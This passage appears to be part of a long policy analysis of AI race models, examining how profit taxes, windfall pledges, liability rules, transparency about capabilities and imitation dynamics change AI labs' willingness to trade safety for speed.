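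Thresholds tied to world output, as in the Windfall Clause, adjust for economic growth but not for how profits are split between winner and loser. In principle, a law could use the runner-up's profit as the threshold. A 50 percent rate on everything above it would lower enmity from 0.80 to 0.67 at any scale of profits. The winner would also owe less tax if its rival did well, which should make it less eager to crush the rival. But officials would have to decide which companies were in the same race, and the rule would give those companies another reason to cooperate on prices.

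Companies could also avoid a progressive tax by splitting up. If A won and divided its $100 billion profit among five subsidiaries, each would earn $20 billion and owe nothing, and enmity would return to 0.80. Splitting up would not avoid a proportional tax, because the total tax is the same however the profit is divided.

O'Keefe and colleagues would deal with subsidiaries by binding the parent company and adding up the profits of everything it owns. They also argue that a company would gain little by selling its AI to an outsider, since the sale price would count as profit. A breakup would be harder to prevent. If A's shareholders received shares in five independent companies, each company would have its own exemption, and the same people would still own the whole prize.

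A company could weaken the tax without breaking up by moving profits abroad. If A shifted $40 billion of its $100 billion to a country that did not tax it, A would keep $80 billion and enmity would be 0.75 instead of 0.67. Windfall Trust cites estimates that companies shift about 40 percent of global corporate profits offshore.

Windfall Trust proposes building on an international agreement that sets a minimum tax of 15 percent for multinational companies with revenue of at least €750 million. The rate would gradually rise for the most profitable ones. The group admits that the plan is unlikely to succeed, since the minimum tax is going ahead without covering American multinationals, which include several of the leading AI companies. The revenue threshold would also need to change. A and B would be far above it whether they won or lost, so a higher minimum rate would act as a proportional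 tax in their race.

The winner might also get the tax repealed. Of the two companies, only the winner would owe tax in a bracket that starts at the loser's profit, and the winner would have more money to spend on lobbying. If both companies expect a 50 percent chance of repeal, they expect the winner to keep $80 billion on average. Enmity is then 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 33 percent instead of 25 percent.

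O'Keefe and colleagues expect that a tax would be much harder to introduce after one company had won. They worry that a company with such large profits could evade the law or corrupt the people who enforce it. But they also think mass unemployment and concentrated wealth might lead the public to demand that governments tax or seize the winnings. Companies that already expect this have less to gain from winning than their profit forecasts suggest, and a new tax would change their behavior less.

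The US Congress taxed excess profits at up to 95 percent during the Second World War and had dropped that tax by the mid-1950s. Its progressive corporate tax rates lasted longer, from 1936 to 2017, according to the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax avoidance. But by the end, any company with more than about $18 million in taxable income paid a flat 35 percent on all of it, so for companies the size of A and B, the tax had stopped being progressive long before Congress abolished the brackets.

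## What teams know about each other's capability

So far, Companies A and B have chosen their safety levels without knowing their own or each other's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. In both cases A and B take more risk than when they know neither, and a tax that narrows the gap between winning and losing helps them less. Neither these models nor the later ones that build on them include a tax, so the tax calculations below extend them.

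### When each team knows only its own capability

If more capable teams choose higher safety levels, but not so high that they lose their lead, the most capable team wins. A team with capability *x* then beats all *n* − 1 rivals with probability (*x*/μ)^(*n* − 1).

If this team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its score rises by ε and it overtakes rivals that are slightly more capable. How many it overtakes depends on how close together the scores are. If safety rises with capability at the rate *s*′, scores rise only at the rate 1 − *s*′, so the cut takes the team past rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − *s*′) above its own. Its chance of winning goes up by

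ε(*n* − 1)*x*^(*n* − 2) / [(1 − *s*′)μ^(*n* − 1)].

As in the simpler version, winning instead of losing is worth *se*, and the cut costs ε times the probability that the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the cost and canceling what they share leaves

(*n* − 1)*es* / (1 − *s*′) = *x*.

A safety level that is a fixed multiple of capability solves this equation:

*s*(*x*) = *x* / [*e*(*n* − 1) + 1],

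with a maximum of 1. For two teams, this is *x*/(1 + *e*). At an enmity of 0.8, a company with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.5, while a company with a capability of 0.3 chooses about 0.17. The strong company will probably win, so it has a lot to lose from a disaster. The weak one wins only if its rival is even weaker, so extra risk costs it little.

### When every team knows every capability

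If capabilities are public, only the two most capable teams matter. As in the Windfall Clause calculations, a leader ahead by Δ can raise its safety level to Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, before the runner-up wants to undercut it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also give the runner-up's safety level, which is (1 − *e*) times the leader's. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity (*e*) of 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.25 and the runner-up's is 0.05. The runner-up is just short of overtaking, so the leader would lose the race if it became any more careful. Two companies that know they are exactly equal in capability both choose a safety level of zero, however little they mind losing.

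### What the same narrowing achieves

The table shows the risk of disaster for two teams with a capability range of 1.

| Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 63% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |
| Close to 0 | 0% | 33% | Close to 0% |

Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 eliminates the risk when teams know nothing about capability, but lowers it by 25 percentage points when capabilities are public and by only 11 when each team knows only its own. A realistic tax has a smaller effect. The 50 percent tax on profit above $20 billion lowers the risk for A and B from 37.5 to 25 percent when they know neither capability, from 59 to 52 percent when they know both, and from 63 to 60 percent when each knows only its own.

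The case for the Windfall Clause also weakens when capabilities are private. In the earlier example based on the model of Bova and colleagues, where capabilities are public, pledging half the prize to causes that the companies value as much as their own money lowers the risk from 23 to 12 percent. When capabilities are private, the same pledge lowers it from 19 to 13 percent, a reduction about half as large.

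Ignorance of capabilities is never more dangerous than private or public knowledge of them. Public capabilities are safer than private ones in most of the table, but more dangerous in the Windfall Clause example, where the capability range is wider. Armstrong and colleagues summarize their results by saying that more information means more danger, but as they acknowledge in the body of the paper, this doesn't always hold between private and public capabilities.

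A wider range of capabilities makes dangerous situations less likely, and more sharply so when capabilities are private than when they are public. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. With two teams, the chance of that is inversely proportional to the square of the range. When capabilities are public, the danger arises when the second-best team is close behind the leader, and the chance of that is inversely proportional to the range.

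The same reasoning explains why more competitors can make a race with private capabilities safer. At an enmity of 0.5 and a range of 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent. At a range of 4, the same increase lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

### Why private knowledge weakens the effect

In the formula for two teams, *x*/(1 + *e*), a team's safety level never exceeds its own capability. A company with a capability of 0.3 therefore takes a risk of at least 70 percent, even if a tax has removed nearly all of the gap. This is why the risk in the bottom row of the table is still 33 percent, although teams with almost no enmity hardly care who wins and so should have no reason to take risks.

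Suppose every team starts at full safety and enmity is 0.05. The weakest possible team almost never wins, so extra risk barely lowers its expected payoff. It gains only 0.05 by overtaking a rival, but that is enough to make it cut its safety. Slightly stronger teams now lose some races to a less careful rival. They would rather win those races themselves, so they cut their safety too, and the cuts spread to stronger teams until all the scores are nearly equal. A company that then slows down to add precautions loses the race to a weaker rival that has cut its safety even more.

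If enmity is exactly zero, the weakest team has no reason to be the first to cut safety, so full safety for everyone is also an equilibrium. With any enmity above zero, full safety is no longer an equilibrium. This result is a poor guide to policy because it depends on such a tiny difference. It also depends on the rule that the team with the highest score always wins.

### When luck helps decide the winner

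Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that rule. In the earlier example of their model, a lead of 0.1 gives a team a 62 percent chance of winning. If both teams are fully safe, even the weakest possible team wins about 14 percent of the time, so it has something to lose by taking more risk. With a capability range of 1, full safety is then an equilibrium at any enmity up to about 0.28, even though capabilities are private. A tax that lowered enmity to that level could make the race safe, which no tax could do if luck played no part.

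Luck also improves safety when two companies know they are equally capable. Without it, they take no precautions. At the same decisiveness, their safety level is 0.4/*e*, where *e* is enmity, so halving enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers the risk from 50 percent to zero. If a lead of 0.1 instead gives an 88 percent chance of winning, their safety level is 0.1/*e*, and the same change in enmity lowers the risk only from 87.5 to 75 percent.

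In simulations with public capabilities, Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise find that a little enmity does more harm when decisiveness is high. In a highly decisive race, risk climbs steeply as enmity begins to rise, then levels off near its maximum, so a tax that reduces a large gap to a moderate one may achieve little. The effect is worse if the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's.

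Decisiveness also affects whether secrecy is safer than openness. In a simulated race with an enmity of 0.9 and a capability range of 1.44, secrecy is safer only if a lead of 0.1 gives more than about a 65 percent chance of winning. Below that, openness is safer, because a team that is far behind can see that cutting corners won't help much. The case for secrecy is not strong even in a very decisive race. If luck plays no part, the formulas from 2013 give a risk of about 49.5 percent in this example whether capabilities are public or private.

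The paper illustrates these effects with Cold War history. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build more missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that Soviet leaders might have prevented the buildup by revealing how few missiles they had. They contrast this with the launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, which showed that the Soviet Union was a close rival and made the United States speed up its satellite program.

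These cases fit the model only loosely. Building more missiles is different from skipping precautions, and the United States was not actually behind in the missile race. But the missile example does show that teams respond to how capable they believe their rivals to be. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

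Beliefs about decisiveness can also be wrong. A company that overestimates how much a small lead is worth will cut safety more than its real position justifies. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues cited the excitement over language models as hype that could have this effect. Progress since then has made it a poor example, but the mechanism doesn't depend on it.

### A tax on only one of the racers

A national tax might apply to one company in a race but not to its foreign rival. When capabilities are public and the highest score always wins, the tax's effect depends on which company is ahead. The leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, where *e* is the runner-up's enmity, because the runner-up decides whether to undercut. Taxing only the leader makes winning less valuable to the leader but leaves the runner-up just as willing to cut corners, so the leader's safety level does not change.

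The next table shows a race in which one company leads by 0.2 and both start with an enmity of 0.8. The tax halves the enmity of any company it reaches. The last column uses the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues and again assumes that a lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning.

| Companies the tax reaches | Risk if the highest score always wins | Risk if luck matters |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75% | 47% |
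| Leader only | 75% | 36% |
| Runner-up only | 50% | 20% |
| Both | 50% | 3% |

When luck affects who wins, taxing only the leader improves safety somewhat, because the leader no longer has to match every safety cut its rival makes. Taxing only the runner-up still improves safety more than twice as much.

A government usually has to pass a tax before it knows which company will be ahead. If it taxes one of two companies that are equally likely to lead, and luck plays no part, the average risk with a capability range of 1 falls from 59 to 47 percent. Taxing both would lower it to 35 percent. A government that can tax only its own company, and expects that company to stay ahead, should expect a much smaller reduction than the 12-point average.

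Paying the runner-up improves safety even where taxing it is impossible. If Company A had to give B $20 billion after winning safely, B would have $40 billion after losing, and its enmity would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. With a lead of 0.2, A could raise its safety level from 0.25 to 0.33 without risking B overtaking it. But few legislatures would want to tax a domestic company to pay a foreign one.

Safety also depends on how much a disaster would hurt each competitor. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may mind a disaster more than autocracies do. In their model, even a state that minds a disaster a great deal chooses a lower safety level when its rival minds it less. In Polborn's model, the player who values winning most sets the risk for everyone. This raises a similar problem for a profit tax, because the companies that most need to face it may be outside its reach.

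### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

The ceiling on how far firms go in *Racing to Ruin* depends on each firm seeing immediately when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh also study what happens when the news arrives after a random delay. Until its rival notices and stops too, a firm that stops first keeps losing customers while its own technology stands still, and a disaster can still happen. If the news arrives too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, though there are also equilibria in which the firms stop. If the news arrives fast enough, the firms stop in every equilibrium, but usually somewhat late, because each would like the other to stop first.

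In their main example, the longest average delay that rules out endless racing is

(λ − α + β) / (*r*α).

Here λ is the hazard, *r* is the rate at which firms discount future profit, and α and β, as before, measure how a firm's profit responds to its own technology and to its rival's. With λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and *r* = 0.1, the limit is 15 units of time. If the firms kept racing, a disaster would come after one unit on average, so the rival would probably notice too late. Stopping is still worthwhile because there is a small chance that the rival notices in time, which would secure a long stream of safe profit.

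A proportional tax does not change this limit. A progressive tax with a *p* of 0.3, as in the earlier examples, multiplies α and β by 0.7 and raises the limit to about 24 units. The progressive tax therefore makes up for some lack of transparency, although the firms in this example could already tolerate a very long delay without it.

Distrust is a bigger obstacle than delay. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be of a type that never stops, whatever happens. If news takes two units of time on average, the outcome in their example depends on the probability that each firm gives to its rival being willing to stop:

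- Below about 9 percent, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between about 9 and 17 percent, they may stop at once or race forever.
- Above about 17 percent, two willing firms are increasingly unlikely to race forever. At 50 percent, the chance is at most 4.4 percent.

The firms need so little trust because the hazard is so high. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, they race forever whenever that probability is below about 38 percent. The progressive tax lowers this threshold to about 21 percent. The tax makes racing less profitable, so a firm risks less by stopping when it isn't sure its rival will follow. But a tax would have no effect on a rival that really doesn't care about profit, and a firm that is sure it faces such a rival will keep racing.

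Faster news can also make cooperation harder. Two firms can both stop at an agreed time, or one can stop first and wait for the other to notice. Faster news reduces what a firm loses by stopping first, but it also tempts a firm that has agreed to stop to keep going a little longer, until it has checked that its rival stopped.

Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. In the example with a hazard of 1, the firms can agree to stop if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If the delay is shorter, the agreement fails because each firm is tempted to check first. Going first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56 units, so the firms always race when the delay is between those two values. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm when rivals trust each other very little, but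 the problem disappears with enough trust.

### Models that rivals cannot see

AI companies can't test systems that their rivals are still using only internally. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh extend their model of racing and pacing by adding a fixed lag between building a system and deploying it. In this version, rivals can't see a system until it is deployed, and it creates neither profit nor danger before then.

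A longer lag in detecting a rival's speed makes cheating more attractive. A firm that has agreed to pace itself can secretly go at full speed, and its rival won't find out until the lag is over. By then the firm has a lead that the rival can't close, since neither can go faster than full speed. That lead brings the cheating firm higher profits until a disaster ends them.

Firms can't sustain restraint at any lag when the hazard is below the lower cutoff for pacing, but they can at every lag when it is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain restraint only up to a maximum lag. The next table gives this maximum for the earlier example with α = 2 and β = 1. Firms discount future profit at a rate of 3 per unit of time, as in several of the paper's examples.

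| Hazard | Longest lag with no tax or a proportional tax | Longest lag with a progressive tax, *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Restraint impossible | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | No limit |
| 1.1 | No limit | No limit |

The model has no fixed unit of time. If one unit is ten years, firms discount profits at 30 percent a year, and a hazard of 0.6 means a risk of about 6 percent a year. On that scale, restraint without a tax breaks down if firms can hide their newest systems for more than about ten and a half months. The progressive tax raises that limit to about four and a half years because it reduces the value of the lead that a firm could build in secret.

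Companies could get a similar benefit by shortening the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier AI systems, track the companies' internal progress. In their example without a tax, cutting the lag from 0.2 to 0.05 units would make restraint possible at a hazard of 0.6. Companies might still race, because racing together remains an equilibrium at every lag.

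The assumption that an undeployed system is harmless is the weakest part of this extension. In May 2026, METR published an assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. If those systems can cause a disaster before anyone outside knows they exist, a hidden race is more dangerous than the model implies. But the added danger would also fall on the firm that cheats, making cheating somewhat less attractive.

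### Safety warnings that reveal progress

Companies also choose what to disclose, and safety information can reveal their position in the race. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI lab that can warn others about a dangerous capability only after seeing verifiable evidence of it. A rival that reads the warning learns about the danger, but also that the lab has probably made progress. When evidence of danger is a strong enough sign of a competitive threat, the rival sometimes responds by speeding up.

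A government might want to spend some of the revenue from a profit tax on rewarding labs that report dangers. In one of Ding's equilibria, a larger reward leads to more warnings, but also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. The rival's belief about the lab's progress after a warning stays the same. At that level of belief, the rival is indifferent between speeding up and holding back, so it can speed up more often without believing anything different. Regulators who saw that the reports looked much the same as before could easily miss the change in the rival's behavior.

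Ding finds that a reward can still reduce the risk of an accident, but only up to a limit, and only if the lab has little to lose from one. A lab with more at stake already has a reason to warn people. Adding a confidential channel can also make rivals much less likely to try to catch up after each warning. A government that wants companies to be open about danger without telling their rivals how close the race is may do better to spend the money on such a channel than on a larger reward.

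## What still drives the race when the prize shrinks

Even if a tax took the whole prize, AI companies would still have reasons to hurry. Moving faster would let them start earning their other profits sooner, and part of the harm from going too fast would fall on their rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates these motives from the contest for the prize, so it can help estimate how much pressure to hurry would remain after such a tax. The tax calculations below extend the papers' models.

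### Why a lab refuses to wait a month

The model has three labs, and each chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research. A disaster at any lab wipes out all three. Otherwise, each lab keeps a base value, and one also wins the prize. Arriving early improves a lab's chances of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time.

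Suppose each lab's base value is $100 billion and the prize is $300 billion, which fits the paper's assumption that the prize makes up half of the labs' total value. If the three labs are level, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize and expects $200 billion if no disaster happens.

Delaying by a month costs a lab $0.5 billion, or 0.25 percent of its expected payoff, because it gets its money later and the paper discounts future money at 3 percent a year. The delay costs another $5 billion, or 2.5 percent, because it lowers the lab's chance of winning the prize by about 1.7 percentage points. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if waiting raises the chance of avoiding a disaster by at least 2.75 percent, for example from 25 to 25.7 percent.

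But one lab's delay makes only one of the three labs safer. If all three waited, the benefit would be three times as large. So a lab waits only when a month's delay by everyone would improve the chance of avoiding a disaster by at least 8.25 percent. For *N* labs, the required benefit is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)*f*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and *f* is the prize's share of the labs' total value.

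The 8.25 percent has three parts:

- Impatience accounts for 0.25 percent. A common limit on research would have to clear only this hurdle, because the labs' odds stay the same when they all slow down together.
- The harm that each lab ignores accounts for 0.5 percent. A lab pays the full cost of its own delay, but two thirds of the benefit goes to its rivals.
- The contest for the prize accounts for the other 7.5 percent.

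With this hurdle, the labs race as described earlier: each puts half of its computing power into capability research, and the risk of disaster is 75 percent. Under the common limit that would be best for the three labs together, they would put 0.06 percent of their computing power into capability research. The risk would then be about 6 percent if safety research kept its 5 percent share.

### Taxing the prize but not the base

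A proportional tax on both the base value and the prize changes nothing here, because the prize still makes up half of the total. A tax of two thirds on the prize alone leaves a prize of $100 billion, a quarter of the total. A month's head start is then worth half as much relative to the lab's expected earnings, and the required benefit falls to 4.5 percent.

In the paper's own calculation, a prize of this relative size leads labs to put 8.4 percent of their computing power into capability research, with a 49 percent risk of disaster. The next table extends the calculation to other tax rates, assuming that the labs place no value on how the government spends the revenue.

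| Tax on the prize | Prize's share of total value | Benefit needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power for capability research | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| One third | 40% | 6.8% | 24% | 65% |
| One half | 33% | 5.8% | 15% | 59% |
| Two thirds | 25% | 4.5% | 8.4% | 49% |
| 85 percent | 13% | 2.7% | 3% | 33% |
| All of it | 0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 12% |

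Taxing the first third of the prize lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, while taxing the last third lowers it by 37. A common limit that could delay the labs by at most 12 months would leave a risk of 47 percent, about the same as a two-thirds tax.

A tax on the base value has the opposite effect. If the government took two thirds of the base value and none of the prize, the prize would make up three quarters of what remained. The labs would then put everything except their safety budget into capability research, and the risk would rise to 81 percent. A tax on today's AI products could have this effect if it reduced what a lab would keep after losing but didn't reduce the prize.

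### How dangerous the labs believe the race is

These numbers are illustrative. The 75 percent risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much a month's head start is worth. The paper infers that value from how strong the contest must be for labs that face a 75 percent risk to choose 50 percent research anyway, so the result is bound to be large. If real labs race because they think the danger is smaller, the prize may matter much less to them.

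The paper also runs the model with a 25 percent risk at full speed. The contest then accounts for only about 1 percent of a required benefit of 1.7 percent, and impatience and ignored harm still account for 0.75 percent. Each dollar of prize tax achieves less:

| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 75% | 25% |
| Two thirds of the prize taxed | 49% | 17% |
| Whole prize taxed | 12% | 10% |
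| Common limit on research | 6% | 4% |

If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, the labs would put more than half of their computing power into capability research even without a prize, so taxing the prize could not bring that share below half. This is awkward for supporters of a tax, because surveys of AI researchers cited in the paper give median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent. But those surveys did not ask specifically about a full-speed race, which the paper argues should be more dangerous than the general estimates suggest.

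The labs could also underestimate the risk. Suppose the real risk at full speed is 75 percent but the labs believe it is 25 percent. A two-thirds tax on the prize would lower the real risk only to about 60 percent, and a tax on the whole prize would still leave it at about 40 percent. The same tax would lower the risk more if the labs were convinced of the danger.

Impatience matters more if investors demand higher returns. If the discount rate is 10 percent a year instead of 3, and the contest is again set so that the labs choose 50 percent research, a tax that took the whole prize would leave a risk of about 30 percent instead of 12.

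### The harm that falls on rivals

In the 75 percent case, removing the prize closes 91 percent of the difference in risk between the race and the common limit. This figure depends on removing the prize first, so it does not show that the harm to rivals is unimportant. If each lab instead took full account of the harm to the others but still competed for the whole prize, it would accept a month's delay for a benefit of only 2.75 percent, and the risk would be 33 percent. Removing the prize after that would close only 39 percent of the original difference.

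The two causes multiply each other. A head start is worth 2.5 percent to a lab, but it counts as 7.5 percent in the hurdle because the lab ignores two thirds of the harm. A policy that addressed both causes could therefore be less extreme than one that addressed only the prize. If the government taxed two thirds of the prize and made each lab bear the full harm of its own research, the risk would fall to about 20 percent.

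A binding limit on every lab's research would deal with both causes directly. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, requires safety controls and audits but includes no penalties and no limit on speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* therefore concludes that the accord will not slow the race, although the audits might make the labs safer in other ways.

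One lab acting alone would reduce the risk much less than a common limit would. If it cut its research to the 0.06 percent that the limit would require, its two rivals would slow only from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the risk would be 57 percent.

A prize tax could make it harder for one lab to set an example by slowing down. When one of three labs slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is more than three times the base value, and speed up if it is less. The contest between the rivals becomes closer, so each has more to gain from speed. But each also expects to earn more, and so has more to lose in a disaster. The second effect is stronger only when the prize is large. In the example, the prize is exactly three times the base value before the tax and equal to it afterward, so the rivals would not respond without the tax and would speed up slightly with it. The tax still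 makes the race safer overall.

Publishing research would also remove both causes in principle. If every lab released its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would bring the whole industry closer to danger. The labs would then choose the same pace as under the common limit without any tax. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign competitors, which the model does not include.

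### When a tax changes who competes

A tax might also push a lab out of the race. In the three-lab model, removing one lab lowers the risk from 75 to 53 percent, if the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. A two-thirds tax on the prize that also drove out one lab would lower the risk to about 35 percent.

But a company may keep racing even when it expects winning to be bad for it. Suppose an AI has an even chance of causing a disaster that would cost the company $150 billion, whoever builds it, and that the company gains $100 billion if it builds the AI first and nothing goes wrong. If the company wins the race, it loses $25 billion on average. If it stays out and a rival builds an equally risky AI, it expects to lose $75 billion. Entering with an even chance of winning reduces the expected loss to $50 billion, so the company enters.

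A 50 percent tax on the gain would raise the expected loss from entering to $62.5 billion. Entering would still be better than staying out, as it would at any tax rate below 100 percent. But the tax can change the decision if entering costs money. For example, with an entry cost of $20 billion that it can't deduct, the company would enter without the 50 percent tax but not with it.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this kind of race begins when the number of firms exceeds a critical level. Below that level, achieving artificial general intelligence has a positive expected payoff for the firms.

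The same cutoff determines whether richer firms are safer. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner. When there are few firms, they can use the extra resources for safety as well as speed, and the risk may fall. Above the cutoff, they make a disaster more likely. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, that the answer "isn't always to tax or restrict resources." She suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

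A profit tax could reduce AI labs' budgets, because the labs depend on investors, who may put in less money if they expect to keep less of the prize. Smaller budgets should make a crowded race safer, but they could make a race between a few firms more dangerous, because safety research would lose funding too. If the tax also drives out some firms, it could turn a crowded race into one between a few. Their exit would then reduce the risk, while further cuts to the budgets of the remaining firms would start to increase it.

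A government could try to keep the benefit of fewer competitors by paying for safety research at the firms that stay. But it would have to find the money before the race ended, because a tax on the winner raises nothing until someone wins. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see a case for a cautious public project. According to UChicago Harris, a project that put safety ahead of speed could offer a safer route to the technology and encourage private competitors to be more careful.

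### A small prize and a very large loss

A prize does not have to be large to cause a dangerous race. In the model by Polborn, where the least careful player sets the risk for everyone, let *v* be the prize as a fraction of what a player would lose in a catastrophe, and let α be decisiveness. With two players and a danger that rises steadily as they loosen their precautions, the safest equilibrium satisfies

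probability of catastrophe / probability of no catastrophe = α*v* / (4 + 2*v*).

When *v* is small, only the product of the prize and decisiveness matters much. In the earlier case with a 42 percent risk, the prize is worth a tenth of the loss, but α is 30, so a player whose technology is 10 percent stronger wins about 95 percent of the time.

The loss here is not a taxable profit, so even a proportional tax reduces the risk. A 50 percent tax lowers it from 42 to about 27 percent, and a 90 percent tax lowers it to about 7 percent. But if α rose from 30 to 300, the risk under the 90 percent tax would return to about 43 percent. A very small prize can create as much risk when customers all move to the best system as a large prize does when they spread out.

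The model also has an equilibrium in which everyone takes the greatest possible risk, however small the prize. If one player is fully reckless, another player's caution reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. No tax below 100 percent removes this equilibrium. Polborn cites an argument that players would naturally settle on the safest equilibrium, and notes that the safest equilibrium is the only one that remains if players choose one after another. This is less reassuring if labs can't see each other's precautions.

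### Charging a company for the danger it creates

Instead of reducing the prize, a government could make a company pay for deploying an unsafe system. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calculates how large this liability would have to be. In that model's earlier example, deployment costs $30 billion and the AI has an even chance of being safe. Suppose also that the winner takes everything and a disaster would cost each of the two players $200 billion.

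Each player is willing to deploy once the AI is worth $60 billion. At a value of $100 billion, a player that deploys first expects to lose $80 billion, because it risks a disaster and pays for deployment. But it expects to lose $100 billion if its rival deploys first, so it goes ahead. Deploying first would break even only at a value of $260 billion. The paper calls the range from $60 billion to $260 billion the "suicide region." The two players together would do best to wait until the AI was worth $460 billion, because a disaster would hurt both.

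To make the first player wait that long, the liability has to be $400 billion, twice the loss to each player. It has to include the first player's own loss as well as the rival's, because a shared disaster doesn't affect when a player deploys.

No company could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, as the paper acknowledges. The rule is more useful for disasters that society would survive, such as a major infrastructure failure. A smaller liability still helps, because in this example every extra $1 billion raises the value at which a player deploys by $1 billion.

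A profit tax could reduce the liability needed to make the players wait until $460 billion. If the government taxes the AI's value at 50 percent and allows no deductions for deployment or the liability, $170 billion would be enough. With full deductions for both, the liability needed would stay at $400 billion.

The formula assumes that a company pays only if its AI turns out to be unsafe. Under the deposit scheme mentioned earlier, however, a company that deployed without an independent safety certificate would lose its deposit even if no disaster followed. Because that loss would be certain, a $200 billion deposit would deter the company as much as a $400 billion liability that it had an even chance of paying. The company would also have to put up the deposit before a disaster could leave it unable to pay.

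The alternative is to share the prize. The player that follows would need to receive about 43 percent of the AI's value for both to wait until $460 billion. If a disaster cost ten times as much, that share would rise to about 49 percent. The required share never exceeds half, however severe the disaster, whereas the required liability grows in proportion to the loss.

### Racing because rivals seem less careful

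Some companies say they need to be at the front because they would handle the technology more responsibly than their competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives the example of xAI, which Elon Musk presented as a correction to rivals whose AI he considered misaligned.

Suppose a player thinks its own AI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50 percent chance. If a disaster would mean a loss of $200 billion, going first seems to save the player $20 billion on average. It is then willing to deploy once its AI is worth about $17 billion, rather than the $50 billion it would require if it thought both systems had a 60 percent chance of being safe. If the loss were $300 billion or more, it would deploy an AI that earned nothing.

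The motive grows with the size of the disaster, so the companies most worried about the danger may be the most eager to go first. A profit tax would not weaken this motive, because the company is trying to prevent a loss. Each company can also hold this belief about the other, although they can't both be right. Independent tests comparing their systems might persuade at least one of them to wait, if the tests came before either deployed.

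## How people and learning populations behave in race games

The models so far assume that each team calculates which choice has the highest payoff and makes it. Real teams may instead copy rivals that seem to be doing well, and people who play race games for money often choose differently from what the models predict. A profit tax can make a race safer only if teams respond to the payoffs it changes.

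### A race in which teams copy success

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of teams that learn by imitation. The teams race in pairs. In each round, each team develops its AI either safely or unsafely, and the two split a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds. A safe team pays a cost *c* per round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe team avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed, *m*.

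The first team to complete *W* development steps wins a final prize, *B*, and teams that finish together share it. A team that is always unsafe loses everything with probability *q*, and one that is unsafe half the time faces half that risk. Only the team that took the risk suffers the loss. The table gives average payoffs per round for teams that never change their behavior.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
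|---|---|---|
| Safe team | *B*/(2*W*) + *b*/2 − *c* | *b*/(*m* + 1) − *c* |
| Unsafe team | (1 − *q*)[*mB*/*W* + *mb*/(*m* + 1)] | (1 − *q*)[*mB*/(2*W*) + *b*/2] |

In the paper's standard example, *b* is 4, *c* is 1, *m* is 1.5, *B* is 10,000 and *W* is 100. If *q* is 60 percent, a safe team earns 51 per round against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. An unsafe team earns about 61 against a safe rival and about 31 against an unsafe one. Two safe teams earn more than two unsafe ones, but a team earns more by being unsafe whichever kind of rival it meets, and other teams see this and become unsafe too.

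In a large population, the strategy that usually takes over is the one that earns more when half of the rivals are safe and half are unsafe. If the prize dwarfs the market benefit, a safe team's two payoffs are roughly *B*/(2*W*) and zero, while an unsafe team's add up to 3*m*(1 − *q*)*B*/(2*W*). Safe development then spreads only if

*q* > 1 − 1/(3*m*).

The prize cancels out, so its size does not affect when unsafe development spreads. At a speed of 1.5, unsafe development spreads whenever the risk of a setback is below 78 percent, but above 33 percent the teams would earn more if they were all safe. With five teams in each race, the 78 percent threshold rises to 94 percent because a single unsafe team can beat all the safe ones.

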